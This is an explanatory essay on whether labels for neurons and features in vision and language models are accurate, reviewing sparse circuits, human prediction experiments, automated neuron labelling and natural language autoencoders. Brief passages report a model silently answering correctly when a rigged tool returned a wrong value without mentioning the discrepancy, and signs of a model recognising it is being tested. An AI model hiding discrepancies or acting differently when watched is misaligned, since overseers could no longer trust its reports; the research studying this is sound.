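Even a single weight is hard to interpret when the neurons it connects are polysemantic. Suppose unit 55, which responds to both cats and car fronts, has a weight of 0.4 to a later neuron that responds to cats and several other things. "Unit 55 excites the later neuron with weight 0.4" is exactly true, but it means that car fronts excite the later neuron too, and the network may need other weights to cancel that effect. If each neuron has five meanings, the weight doesn't show which of the 25 possible connections help the network and which are side effects. Deleting the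 weight can't separate them either, because it changes all 25 at once.

*Visualizing Weights* suggested that sparse networks might help by removing small weights. Gao and colleagues tested this. At the same level of performance on simple tasks, the circuits in their sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in comparable ordinary (dense) models. The circuit for closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark has only 12 nodes and nine connections. But some concepts were still spread over several nodes, and the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match frontier models.

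Small circuits can also misrepresent the network they come from. To extract a circuit, Gao and colleagues switch off as many nodes as they can while keeping performance on one task high. Drori (2026) repeated this in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, with some changes, such as setting the removed nodes to zero instead of their average value. Drori then tried a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, although the model had never learned any such rule. In another circuit, a node that responded to male names in the full model responded to female names once the other nodes were removed.

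In a third test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the extracted circuits were almost always wrong. The sentences used for extraction had paired only names of opposite gender, and a wrong rule worked just as well on those. The weights in such a circuit come straight from the network, but they can compute something different when the rest of the network is removed. Drori concludes that the extraction method is at fault and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising.

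Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ask whether a weight can have a short description of its own. For each sampled weight, their program sets the weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change. A language model then proposes rules that describe those places, such as "a letter after a quotation mark".

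To score a rule, the program keeps the weight switched off except where the rule applies, and calculates

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀) / (L_off − L₀).

L₀ is the model's average prediction error with the weight intact, L_off is the error with the weight off everywhere, and L_rule is the error with the weight on only where the rule applies. A good rule has a recovery close to 1, and its opposite has a recovery close to 0. A rule passes if it applies to no more than half of the text, it recovers at least 75% of the effect, and its opposite recovers at most 25%.

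On new text, about 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models passed reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. The claim that a weight means nothing until we understand both neurons is too strong, because the program describes a weight without labelling either neuron. However, a rule describes only when the weight matters, not how it produces its effect, and most weights have no such rule even in the sparse models.

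### Exact but unreadable

Participants in the 2020 discussion asked whether taking every weight into account would amount to understanding a network, and compared networks with two systems whose rules are completely known. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells changes step by step, and each cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours. Predicting one cell one step ahead is trivial, but predicting a random starting grid a million steps ahead seems to require running the whole process. SHA-256 is a standard procedure that turns any file into a 256-bit fingerprint. Every instruction is public, but its designers made sure the output would have no useful pattern.

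The participants distinguished Life from SHA-256. Life has many stable patterns that people can catalogue, and a program called Hashlife uses its repetitions to skip ahead, but SHA-256 allows no such shortcut. One participant expected trained networks to be more readable than SHA-256 because they learn from a world full of recurring things such as trees and cars. That is a reasonable hope, but whether a given network has such structure would have to be tested.

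A statement can be complete and exact without giving us the kind of understanding we wanted. We know how SHA-256 computes each bit, but we have no short account of which files turn a particular bit on. A full printout of InceptionV1's weights would leave us in a similar position. "Windows above wheels" is useful because it compresses thousands of those weights into a pattern that people can apply to new photographs, and much of that compression comes from the names "window" and "wheel".

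Olah recommends the pictures as more memorable and more informative than a number such as 4b:409. An informative name can be false, unlike one that is only memorable, so the pictures are more than names in the sense that the reply depends on.

The reply does give claims about a circuit a definite meaning. Anyone with a copy of the network can check that "channel A excites this neuron from above, and channel B excites it from below" without looking at a picture. But "channel A responds to windows" is a separate claim about photographs, and the car neuron's weights don't make it true. If it is false, the first claim is still correct but no longer explains how the network recognises cars.

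## Are the labels accurate enough to serve as names?

An experiment can show whether channel A responds to windows. If a feature visualization tells people what a unit responds to, they should be able to predict the unit's activation on photographs they haven't seen.

### Can people predict activations from the pictures?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such experiment on units in the middle of a network, InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images that activate a unit very strongly, next to others that activate it very weakly. The references were either feature visualizations made with the 2017 method or photographs from ImageNet. Participants then chose which of two new photographs activates the unit strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

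In the main experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualizations and 92% with photographs. They answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to chance. A second experiment, with 23 participants, had the same overall result and found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for feature visualizations and 73% for photographs.

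The samples are small, but the gap is much larger than the error margins of four and two percentage points. The pictures carry information about the units, though less than the plain photographs that Borowski and colleagues included as a baseline.

Photographs may have done better partly because a participant can match one dog on grass with another without knowing whether the unit responds to the dog or the grass. The supposed advantage of feature visualizations is that they separate the two.

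A follow-up by much the same group, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested that advantage. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. The square was placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy, and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation, so it helped to know which part of the photograph the unit responds to. A separate group of 50 crowdworkers saw each type of reference image, and two of the researchers took every version of the test as experts.

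| Reference images | Crowdworkers correct | Experts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

People gave about seven more correct answers per hundred with feature visualizations than with no references, but did no better than with photographs. People beat chance without references because they can guess that a prominent object matters more than the background. Someone who always chose the copy with its main object still visible would have scored 63% without knowing anything about the unit.

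The square was large and had a fixed shape, so it often couldn't isolate the part of the photograph that mattered. People also did better when the two squares differed more in their effect. The experiment shows that people got little causal information out of the pictures, though the pictures may contain more. For a typical unit in this test, the pictures therefore gave a label only a little support that didn't depend on the weights.

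In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) returned to the easier task of choosing between two whole photographs and applied it to 767 units in nine networks. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks. With photographs as references, people scored roughly 80% on every network. Feature visualizations helped less on every network tested with both. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and some of the most recent seemed harder.

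In all of these tests, the researchers chose the new photographs from the extremes of a unit's range. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder by keeping the same references but choosing less extreme new photographs, at the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy with photographs as references dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and accuracy with feature visualizations fell close to chance on a harder version. Units that people found easy in the original task didn't reliably stay easy.

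A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99 out of 100 others do, so if "wheel detector" is a good name, it should help with such photographs. The harder task would be unfair if the strongest activations formed a separate group with its own meaning. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. This is some evidence against separate groups, although a smooth distribution could still contain different kinds of images at different activation levels.

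### What the maximum can guarantee

We have reason to expect that a label based on a feature's maximum activation will be less accurate at lower activations, because knowing where a function is highest gives us very little information about its values elsewhere. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) developed this mathematical point into theorems about feature visualization.

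They treat a unit as a function f that assigns an activation between 0 and 1 to every possible image. An ideal feature visualization, Φ(f), consists of the image with the lowest activation, the image with the highest, and these two activations. A user then applies some method D, of any kind, to turn Φ(f) into a prediction for every other image. One simple method is always to guess the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation, which can never be wrong by more than half the range. The first theorem states that no method can guarantee anything better. For every D and every f, there is another function f′ with the same visualization as f for which

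maxₓ |f′(x) − D(Φ(f′))(x)| ≥ ½ (f′_max − f′_min).

The left side is D's largest error over all images x.

An invented example with a single pixel shows why. Suppose two units both have their lowest activation, 0, when the pixel is 0 and their highest, 1, when the pixel is 1. Their visualizations are therefore identical. The first unit's activation rises slowly to 0.01 as the pixel goes from 0 to 0.99, then steeply to 1. The second's rises steeply to 0.99 as the pixel goes from 0 to 0.01, then slowly to 1. When the pixel is 0.5, the first activation is about 0.005 and the second is about 0.995, so if we predict the same value for both units, we must be wrong by at least about 0.495 for one of them.

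The theorem holds even if the user knows that f is a trained neural network, or that f never falls as the pixel values rise. A second theorem shows that no method can guarantee even that the user can tell whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum, unless the user knows much more about the function, for instance that its value changes very slowly as the image changes. Exact prediction is guaranteed only for functions that are constant or that follow a straight line in a single input variable.

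These are worst-case results over all possible images, including meaningless noise, and real units on real photographs may be far from the worst case. Borowski's participants got 82% right. But the theorems imply that such success can't come from the picture alone. It also depends on an assumption about how units behave, perhaps that they respond similarly to things that look similar, and only experiments can show how far that assumption holds.

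Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. They chose the last layer, where every unit stands for one class, so nobody has to guess the correct label. They fed the feature visualization of a class, say cats, back into the network and compared the resulting activations in each earlier layer with those produced by photographs. Written as a formula, their score for a layer is

s = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff).

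Each r is an average rank correlation between two sets of activations. r_vis compares visualizations with photographs of the same class, r_same compares photographs from the same class, and r_diff compares photographs from different classes. If a visualization of a cat activated the same units as a photograph of a cat, s would be about 1.

In roughly the first two thirds of the network, s was close to 0, meaning that a cat visualization was about as similar to cat photographs as a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third. So the visualization and the photographs both activate the cat unit, but largely through different earlier units. If we see whiskers in a feature visualization and conclude that cat photographs activate the unit through whisker detectors, we are assuming that the visualization and the photographs activate it through the same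 earlier units, and this test is evidence against that.

The test covers only last-layer units and the 2017 method, while most of the labels in the Circuits work belong to earlier layers. A visualization of a whole class has strange colours and no proper scene, so some difference from photographs in the early layers is harmless. Geirhos and colleagues accept this for simple features such as colours and edges, but they expect a good visualization to match photographs in the layers that detect parts of objects. They also show that someone who controls a network can make its visualizations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary photographs. They advise researchers to use visualizations for exploring, not confirming, and always together with other methods.

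### How much of a neuron's work happens near the maximum?

A label that fits only a channel's strongest activations might be good enough if those activations accounted for most of the channel's effect on the network. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They switched off one channel at a time and recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and prediction error on each ImageNet test photograph. They then ranked the photographs by how strongly each one activated the channel and calculated what share of the total effect came from the highest-ranked photographs.

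| Photographs included, strongest first | Average share of the channel's effect |
|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 photographs) | 0.26% |
| 0.2% (100 photographs) | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 77% |

A photograph in the top 15 has between eight and nine times the effect of an average one, but such strong activations are very rare. The effect is more concentrated in late layers, where the top 10% of photographs account for 39% of it, compared with 12% in the first layer. These shares may understate the importance of strong activations, because the calculation adds up the size of every change, whether it helps or harms the network. Some of what weak activations contribute may be noise that a label needn't cover.

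A neuron's weaker activations can also have a different subject from its strongest ones. In the last block of ResNet-50, neuron 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. A label based only on the photographs that activate it most would be "snow", which is wrong for much of what it does.

Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron by a weighted list of concepts. For example, with invented weights, neuron 136 might be "2.0 × snow + 0.6 × dog", where each concept counts as 1 if it is clearly present and 0 if it is absent. The predicted activation is 0.6 for a dog on a lawn and 2.6 for a dog in the snow. A program finds the weights by fitting the whole range of activations, and the description can include up to ten concepts. Such a description is more accurate than "snow", but a formula with ten terms loses much of what makes a name attractive.

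### Descriptions that a model writes and another model tests

Experiments on people are slow and expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing every unit they could have sampled from InceptionV1 in their way would cost about $25,000. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI handed both the labelling and the testing to a language model, GPT-4, in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. Oikarinen and Weng summarise the procedure:

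1. GPT-4 reads the five text excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly and writes a short description of what they have in common.
2. GPT-4 then reads new excerpts together with this description, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. A program compares the predictions with the neuron's real activations and calculates the correlation between them.

The score tests a label by correlating the activations the model predicts from it with the neuron's actual activations. For example, a neuron's activations on the words "We visited Paris yesterday" might be 0, 2, 8 and 0. The model might predict 0, 0, 10 and 0 from the description "names of cities", which gives a correlation of 0.97 even though the prediction misses the small response to "visited". It might predict 10, 0, 0 and 0 from the description "pronouns", which gives a correlation of −0.44.

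Bills and colleagues also used a stricter test, in which they replaced the real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's output changed. In Oikarinen and Weng's version for image classifiers, a score of 1 means the output error stays the same, and a score of 0 means the predictions are no better than always using the neuron's average activation. The test measures whether the description captures the activations that matter to the network, not just the general pattern.

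The early results were poor. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and co-wrote *Zoom In*, recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable on the project's most generous measure. Many researchers concluded that neurons were the wrong thing to label and turned to directions found by sparse autoencoders.

More recent work has revived the case for neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, as does Cammarata. Instead of asking a model to look at a few excerpts, they had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and then write a description. They tested the descriptions in three ways:

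- A second model used the description to decide whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to predict strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions into the network repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off.
- A model used the description to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

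The 95% figure comes from an easy comparison, much like Borowski's. A neuron that fires only on baseball scores would rarely fire on random text, so the vague description "sport" could score well. The 73% figure is more impressive because the predictions had to replace the neuron inside the network, but it applies only to strong activations.

Unlike Oikarinen and Weng, Tigges and colleagues find that a large language model's predictions depend mostly on strong activations. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations each time the model ran, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. However, they kept the strongest activations across many neurons at once, while Oikarinen and Weng ranked the photographs for one channel of an image classifier. If language models really do depend mostly on strong activations, labels based on those activations may be much more useful for them than for ResNet-50.

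Cammarata argues that polysemantic neurons have mostly been misunderstood. In a preliminary audit of another model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the neuron "poles" (the positive or negative end of a neuron's range) had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A neuron's training history often explained an odd mixture. For example, one neuron that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also withdraws *Zoom In*'s interpretation of the car circuit as superposition, because no later neuron recovers the car signal from the dog neurons.

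If that is right, labels have a better chance of working as names than they seemed to have in 2020. But Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". A neuron that responds to "iy" and "do it yourself" counts as one thing if we know its history, but as two if we have to predict its activation on a new sentence, so the predictive scores are better evidence than the audit.

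### Translating a whole layer into text

Another group of methods skips individual neurons and translates a layer's activations on one token, taken together as a list of numbers, into ordinary sentences. The best known comes from the AI company Anthropic, where Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work as a pair. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations h and writes a text. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover h. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction ĥ close to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by

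FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average of h over many tokens and E stands for an average over the test data. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The verbalizer first learns to imitate summaries of the preceding text, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The texts have some causal connection with what the model does. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the text for the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" and related words in the text to fit "mouse", then used the reconstructor to turn the difference between the two texts into a change in the model's activations. When the change was strong enough, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead, though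 the method worked only about half the time.

The texts also contain many false statements. One was that the input included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the share of false claims about the input stayed roughly constant during training, even as the texts became more informative. Claims were more reliable when they concerned broad themes rather than details, and when they were repeated on neighbouring tokens.

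Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this is a fault in the method's goal. A text passes the reconstruction test if it contains enough information to pick out the right activations, whether or not it describes them correctly, just as a cloakroom ticket identifies a coat without describing it. Such a text would be a good name if a name only had to distinguish one thing from another. But people want to read "the model plans to rhyme with rabbit" as a true statement about the model, and successful reconstruction is weak evidence that it is true.

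An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this criticism. For each of 40 conversations, the researchers compared the true account of a set of activations with eight accounts of other activations. Their scoring model scored the true account higher in all 320 comparisons. They then replaced the other accounts with fluent versions of the true account in which one, two or four claims were false. The model scored the true account higher in only 56% to 64% of these comparisons, where chance is 50%.

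A high reconstruction score can be misleading because activations on different tokens are often similar. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) corrects for this by rescaling the similarity so that a reconstruction paired with the wrong activations scores 0 on average. If mismatched pairs have an average similarity of 0.6, a reconstruction with a similarity of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. The paper also evaluates the faithfulness of each claim separately, since one overall score can hide a false sentence among true ones.

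Researchers have made some progress on false claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained the verbalizer to narrow down the whole range of activations that fit a text, not just their average. In three model families, this slowed the growth of invented content while keeping the gains in information. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims with extensions, including reading several layers and positions together. They also found that training improves the texts for every auditing task at first, but long training can make them worse for some tasks.

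Despite these faults, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding a model by breaking it into interpretable parts. The team now prioritizes work that could improve AI safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor by reading their output. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's activations directly.

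### Does labelling one network with another restart the regress?

Nobody can explain in any detail how GPT-4 works, so using it to explain a neuron seems like explaining one thing we don't understand with another. If our only reason to believe a label were that GPT-4 wrote it, we would need a reason to trust GPT-4. We might look for one by using a third model to label GPT-4's neurons, but then we would need a reason to trust that model too, and so on.

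A predictive test stops this regress because it compares the label with the neuron's real activations on new text. The label "names of cities" would get the same score no matter who wrote it. Similarly, we don't understand the brains of Borowski's participants, but that gives us no reason to doubt that they were right 82% of the time.

Testing a label is hard without a trustworthy reader, because someone has to turn the words into predictions about the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng note that if one model both writes and reads the labels, its mistakes can cancel out. For example, it might write "names of cities" but apply the phrase to all capitalised words, so the wrong label would score high for a neuron that responds to capital letters. Oikarinen and Weng therefore use different models for the two jobs and choose a reader whose judgments about images match those of people.

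The danger is greater with natural language autoencoders, because the model that writes the descriptions and the model that reads them train together and could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. The descriptions can still be false, however. An autoencoder that starts training from deliberately implausible descriptions can reconstruct activations almost as well as a normal one, even though nearly everything it writes remains implausible.

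Researchers also can't directly check a statement about what a model suspects or intends. They can only test whether such statements become more or less common when they should. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the texts showed signs that Claude was aware of being tested on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations that users had shared for training. This difference is in the expected direction, which supports the method in general but can't confirm a particular sentence about a particular conversation.

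A label can also score well without explaining how the network does what the label describes. EleutherAI, a research group, has described how one could replace part of a sparse autoencoder with a language model that reads descriptions of every feature in a layer, predicts each feature's activation, and puts the predictions back into the original network. If the network behaved almost as before, the descriptions would have passed a demanding test, though in practice the test is complicated by the fact that sparse autoencoders don't reproduce a layer's activations perfectly. But another language model would now be recognising the names of cities, and we wouldn't know how it did so. The predictive test stopped the regress for the label, but the regress returns when we try to explain the ability.

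### Cherry-picked examples and independent checks

Critics also complain that published labels are not a fair sample. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2023 series of posts, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, that interpretability research relies too often on hand-picked examples and too rarely tests whether a method is useful. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticized the field more broadly in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in the magazine AI Frontiers in 2025. They argued that years of research had produced little of practical value, and that AI systems may be too complex to explain briefly enough for people to understand.

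The evidence that the published examples were cherry-picked is mixed. Borowski and colleagues compared units that Olah and colleagues had picked as especially interpretable with units chosen at random. People did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not significant, which would be surprising if the published examples were very unrepresentative. However, this comparison used the easy task and had few participants. In the experiment with covered squares, a few units scored high while most were at or just above chance, so a reader who saw only the best units would overestimate how well the pictures work.

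Proponents can answer that a label is only a hypothesis, which researchers should confirm by other means before relying on it. Seven arguments support the label "curve detector," for example. But researchers have tested few labels this thoroughly, so the answer defends the method more than the thousands of labels already attached to InceptionV1. Agents like those at Goodfire may change this by making it easier to run several tests on every neuron.

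A check on an explanation may itself rely on feature labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Translations of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The researchers checked this with a second method, which estimates how much each feature influences an answer. By this estimate, a feature labelled "ends in 91", active before the tool call, had outweighed one labelled "ends in 92". This is useful support, but the labels of those two features could themselves be wrong.

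In another case, the check needed no labels. An early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The translated activations mentioned that language long before the model used it, often before anything in the question hinted at it. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

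## In image networks, does the chain of explanation end at the pixels?

Tests on new photographs can show that a unit responds to wheels, but not how the network detects wheels, so the regress remains. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, point out that explaining a car feature by features for wheels, windows and car bodies only pushes the question "back by one layer". They suggest tracing the connections back to the pixels. A pixel's value is an amount of red, green or blue, so we can understand it without a label.

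### An induction over layers

The argument that we can always reach the pixels has the form of a mathematical induction:

1. Every unit in the first layer is a known function of the pixels. It takes a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values in a small patch of the image, adds a bias and applies ReLU.
2. If every unit in one layer is a known function of the pixels, so is every unit in the next layer, because the weights fix exactly how to combine them.

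Conclusion: every unit in the network is a known function of the pixels.

None of this uses a label. According to Olah's slides, we must understand the neurons before the weights in every layer except the first. The induction offers a way to avoid this requirement, since we can replace each earlier neuron with its own definition.

In InceptionV1, each first-layer unit has a 7×7 grid of weights for each of the three colours, and the three grids can be displayed together as a small colour picture. Many of these pictures show a Gabor filter, a patch of light and dark stripes that fades out towards its border and responds to edges in one orientation. Others show a contrast between two colours. The picture displays the weights directly, so it can't misrepresent them. Unlike a feature visualization, it is made without a search or a penalty for unnatural images. It also shows what excites the unit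 most, because among all patches with the same total contrast, the one with the same pattern as the weights produces the largest weighted sum.

Even in the first layer, the label "Gabor filter" is only approximate for many units, although the pictures of their weights are exact. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call the network's first-layer units "messy" compared with the clean Gabor filters and colour detectors of other networks. They suspect that the training signal reached this layer only weakly.

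The second step of the induction also has to cover operations that don't appear in the weights. Between some layers, InceptionV1 keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood (max pooling). It also rescales activations according to how active neighbouring channels are (local response normalisation). Both operations follow explicit rules, so the induction still holds. Gorton found that even small differences in the normalisation step, introduced by a widely used conversion of InceptionV1 to another software library, significantly changed the network's behaviour.

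The induction proves that every unit has a definition in terms of pixels. To prove that we can understand every unit, its second step would have to make a stronger claim, that a person who understands one layer and can read the next layer's weights also understands the next layer. This may be true from one layer to the next and still fail over 20 layers, just as someone can follow each line of a long proof without seeing why the theorem holds.

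### A network with four pixels

A tiny invented network shows how tracing a unit to the pixels can correct its label. The image has two pixels in the top row, p₁ and p₂, and two in the bottom row, p₃ and p₄. Each is 0 (black) or 1 (white). Two units look at the pixels and a third combines them:

A = ReLU(p₁ + p₃ − p₂ − p₄)

B = ReLU(p₁ + p₂ − p₃ − p₄)

C = ReLU(A + B − 1)

A responds when the left column is brighter than the right, so we might label it "vertical edge". B responds when the top row is brighter than the bottom, so we might label it "horizontal edge". C adds the two and subtracts a threshold. A vertical edge and a horizontal edge meet at a corner, so "corner" is a natural label for C.

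There are only 16 possible images, so we can check them all. C fires on four, shown in the first four rows of this table. The last three rows show three of the 12 images on which it stays at 0.

| Top row | Bottom row | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | 0 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 | 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 | 0 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 0 | 1 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 0 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
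| 1 0 | 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two images that activate C could be seen as corners. The next two are a horizontal edge and a vertical edge, and C responds to them just as strongly. C fires whenever p₁ is white and p₄ is black, whatever the other two pixels are. "Top left brighter than bottom right" is therefore a better label than "corner". We might have chosen "corner" because of the labels on A and B, but we found the mistake without using those labels.

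There is a quicker way to get the same result. A's weights on the four pixels are (1, −1, 1, −1), and B's are (1, 1, −1, −1). C has a weight of 1 from each, so we add the two lists and get (2, 0, 0, −2). These are C's expanded weights, which show that p₁ excites C, p₄ inhibits it and the other two pixels cancel out. With the bias included, the shortcut gives

C ≈ ReLU(2p₁ − 2p₄ − 1),

which is correct for all 16 images. In general, if W₁ and W₂ are the tables of weights between successive layers, with a row for each earlier unit, the expanded weights are the product W₁W₂. In practice, as *Visualizing Weights* explains, researchers usually get them from the network's gradients after replacing each nonlinear operation with the closest linear one.

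The shortcut ignores the ReLU steps inside A and B, and here it gives the right answer partly by luck. Suppose pixels can also be grey, with p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 1 and the bottom row black. Then A's sum is −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0, and B is 1.5. C is 0 + 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, but the shortcut gives 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. The second pixel affects C for this image, although its expanded weight is zero.

*Visualizing Weights* describes a case where the method helps with a real neuron. Unit 208 in layer 3b responds to images whose centre is black and white. Its strongest inputs come from layer 3a units that detect an absence of colour. Nearly all the large weights into such a 3a unit are negative, so colours switch it off. *Visualizing Weights* multiplies the weights through to the layer before 3a and finds a simple pattern, in which unit 208 responds when there is no colour in the centre. Describing this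 part of the circuit then no longer requires the layer 3a labels, but it still requires knowing that the units one layer further back respond to colour.

### When the expanded weights cancel out

A small change to the four-pixel network makes the shortcut fail completely. We keep A and add a unit that detects the opposite edge, where the right column is brighter:

A′ = ReLU(p₂ + p₄ − p₁ − p₃)

A further unit, E, adds A and A′. It fires on 10 of the 16 images, whenever one column has more white pixels than the other, and reaches 2 when one column is white and the other is black. But the weights of A′ are (−1, 1, −1, 1), the negatives of A's, so E's expanded weights are (0, 0, 0, 0), as if no pixel had any effect on E. The shortcut gives this wrong result because it leaves out ReLU. When either edge is present, ReLU sets the detector for the opposite edge to zero, so the two effects that the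 shortcut adds up never occur together.

InceptionV1 contains units of this kind. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, fifteen units in layer 3a respond to a fine-grained pattern on one side and a smooth pattern on the other, which often occurs at the border between a sharp object and a blurred background. Unit 345 in layer 3b, a boundary detector, takes input from such units in both directions, because either side of a boundary can be the sharp one. Unit 89, in the layer before 3a, strongly affects the high-low frequency detectors. But when *Visualizing Weights* multiplies the weights through from unit 89 to the boundary detector, the influence almost vanishes. A researcher who looked only at these expanded weights would conclude that the boundary detector does not use fine detail.

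The problem starts as early as the second layer. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* reports that Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs with opposite signs. In the second layer, "complex Gabor" units add both members of a pair, as E does, so they respond to an edge regardless of which side is dark. This makes them more useful edge detectors, but the pixel weights that would describe them in a linear network largely cancel.

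Tracing a unit to the pixels still works if we treat such cases separately. E's gradient with respect to the pixels is (1, −1, 1, −1) on images where the left column is brighter and (−1, 1, −1, 1) on images where the right column is brighter. Together these two gradients describe E exactly. *Visualizing Weights* suggests similar methods for real units: computing the gradient for one image at a time, grouping the gradients from many images into a few main cases, or finding the strongest excitation that one unit can produce in another.

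Any network made of weighted sums and ReLU has an exact description of this kind, with one list of pixel weights for each combination of switched-on units. But k units have up to 2ᵏ combinations. The first layer of InceptionV1 has 64 channels, so a single position could have up to 2⁶⁴ combinations (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹). Most probably never occur in photographs, but a full list would still be far too long to read.

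### Seven arguments about curve detectors

The curve detectors in layer 3b are the best real test of whether an explanation can be traced to the pixels, because they are close to the input and researchers have studied them in unusual detail. The main family has ten detectors, each of which responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels in its own range of orientations. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments for the label "curve detector", which differ in how much they rely on other labels.

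| Argument | What the researchers found | Does it need labels for other neurons? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | The optimised images reliably show curves | No |
| Dataset examples | Photographs that activate a unit strongly contain curves in the expected orientation, and moderate activations go with flatter or tilted curves | No |
| Artificial drawings | Drawn curves activate the unit near its preferred orientation, while straight lines and sharp corners don't activate it strongly | No |
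| Rotated photographs | As a photograph turns, one unit stops firing and the unit for the next orientation starts | No, only their activations |
| How the network builds the unit | The weights form a curve-detecting procedure that uses earlier line and curve detectors | Yes, for earlier units |
| How later layers use the unit | Units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces take input from it | Yes, for later units |
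| Hand-set weights | A network that researchers wrote by hand behaves much like the original | Not if it starts from the pixels |

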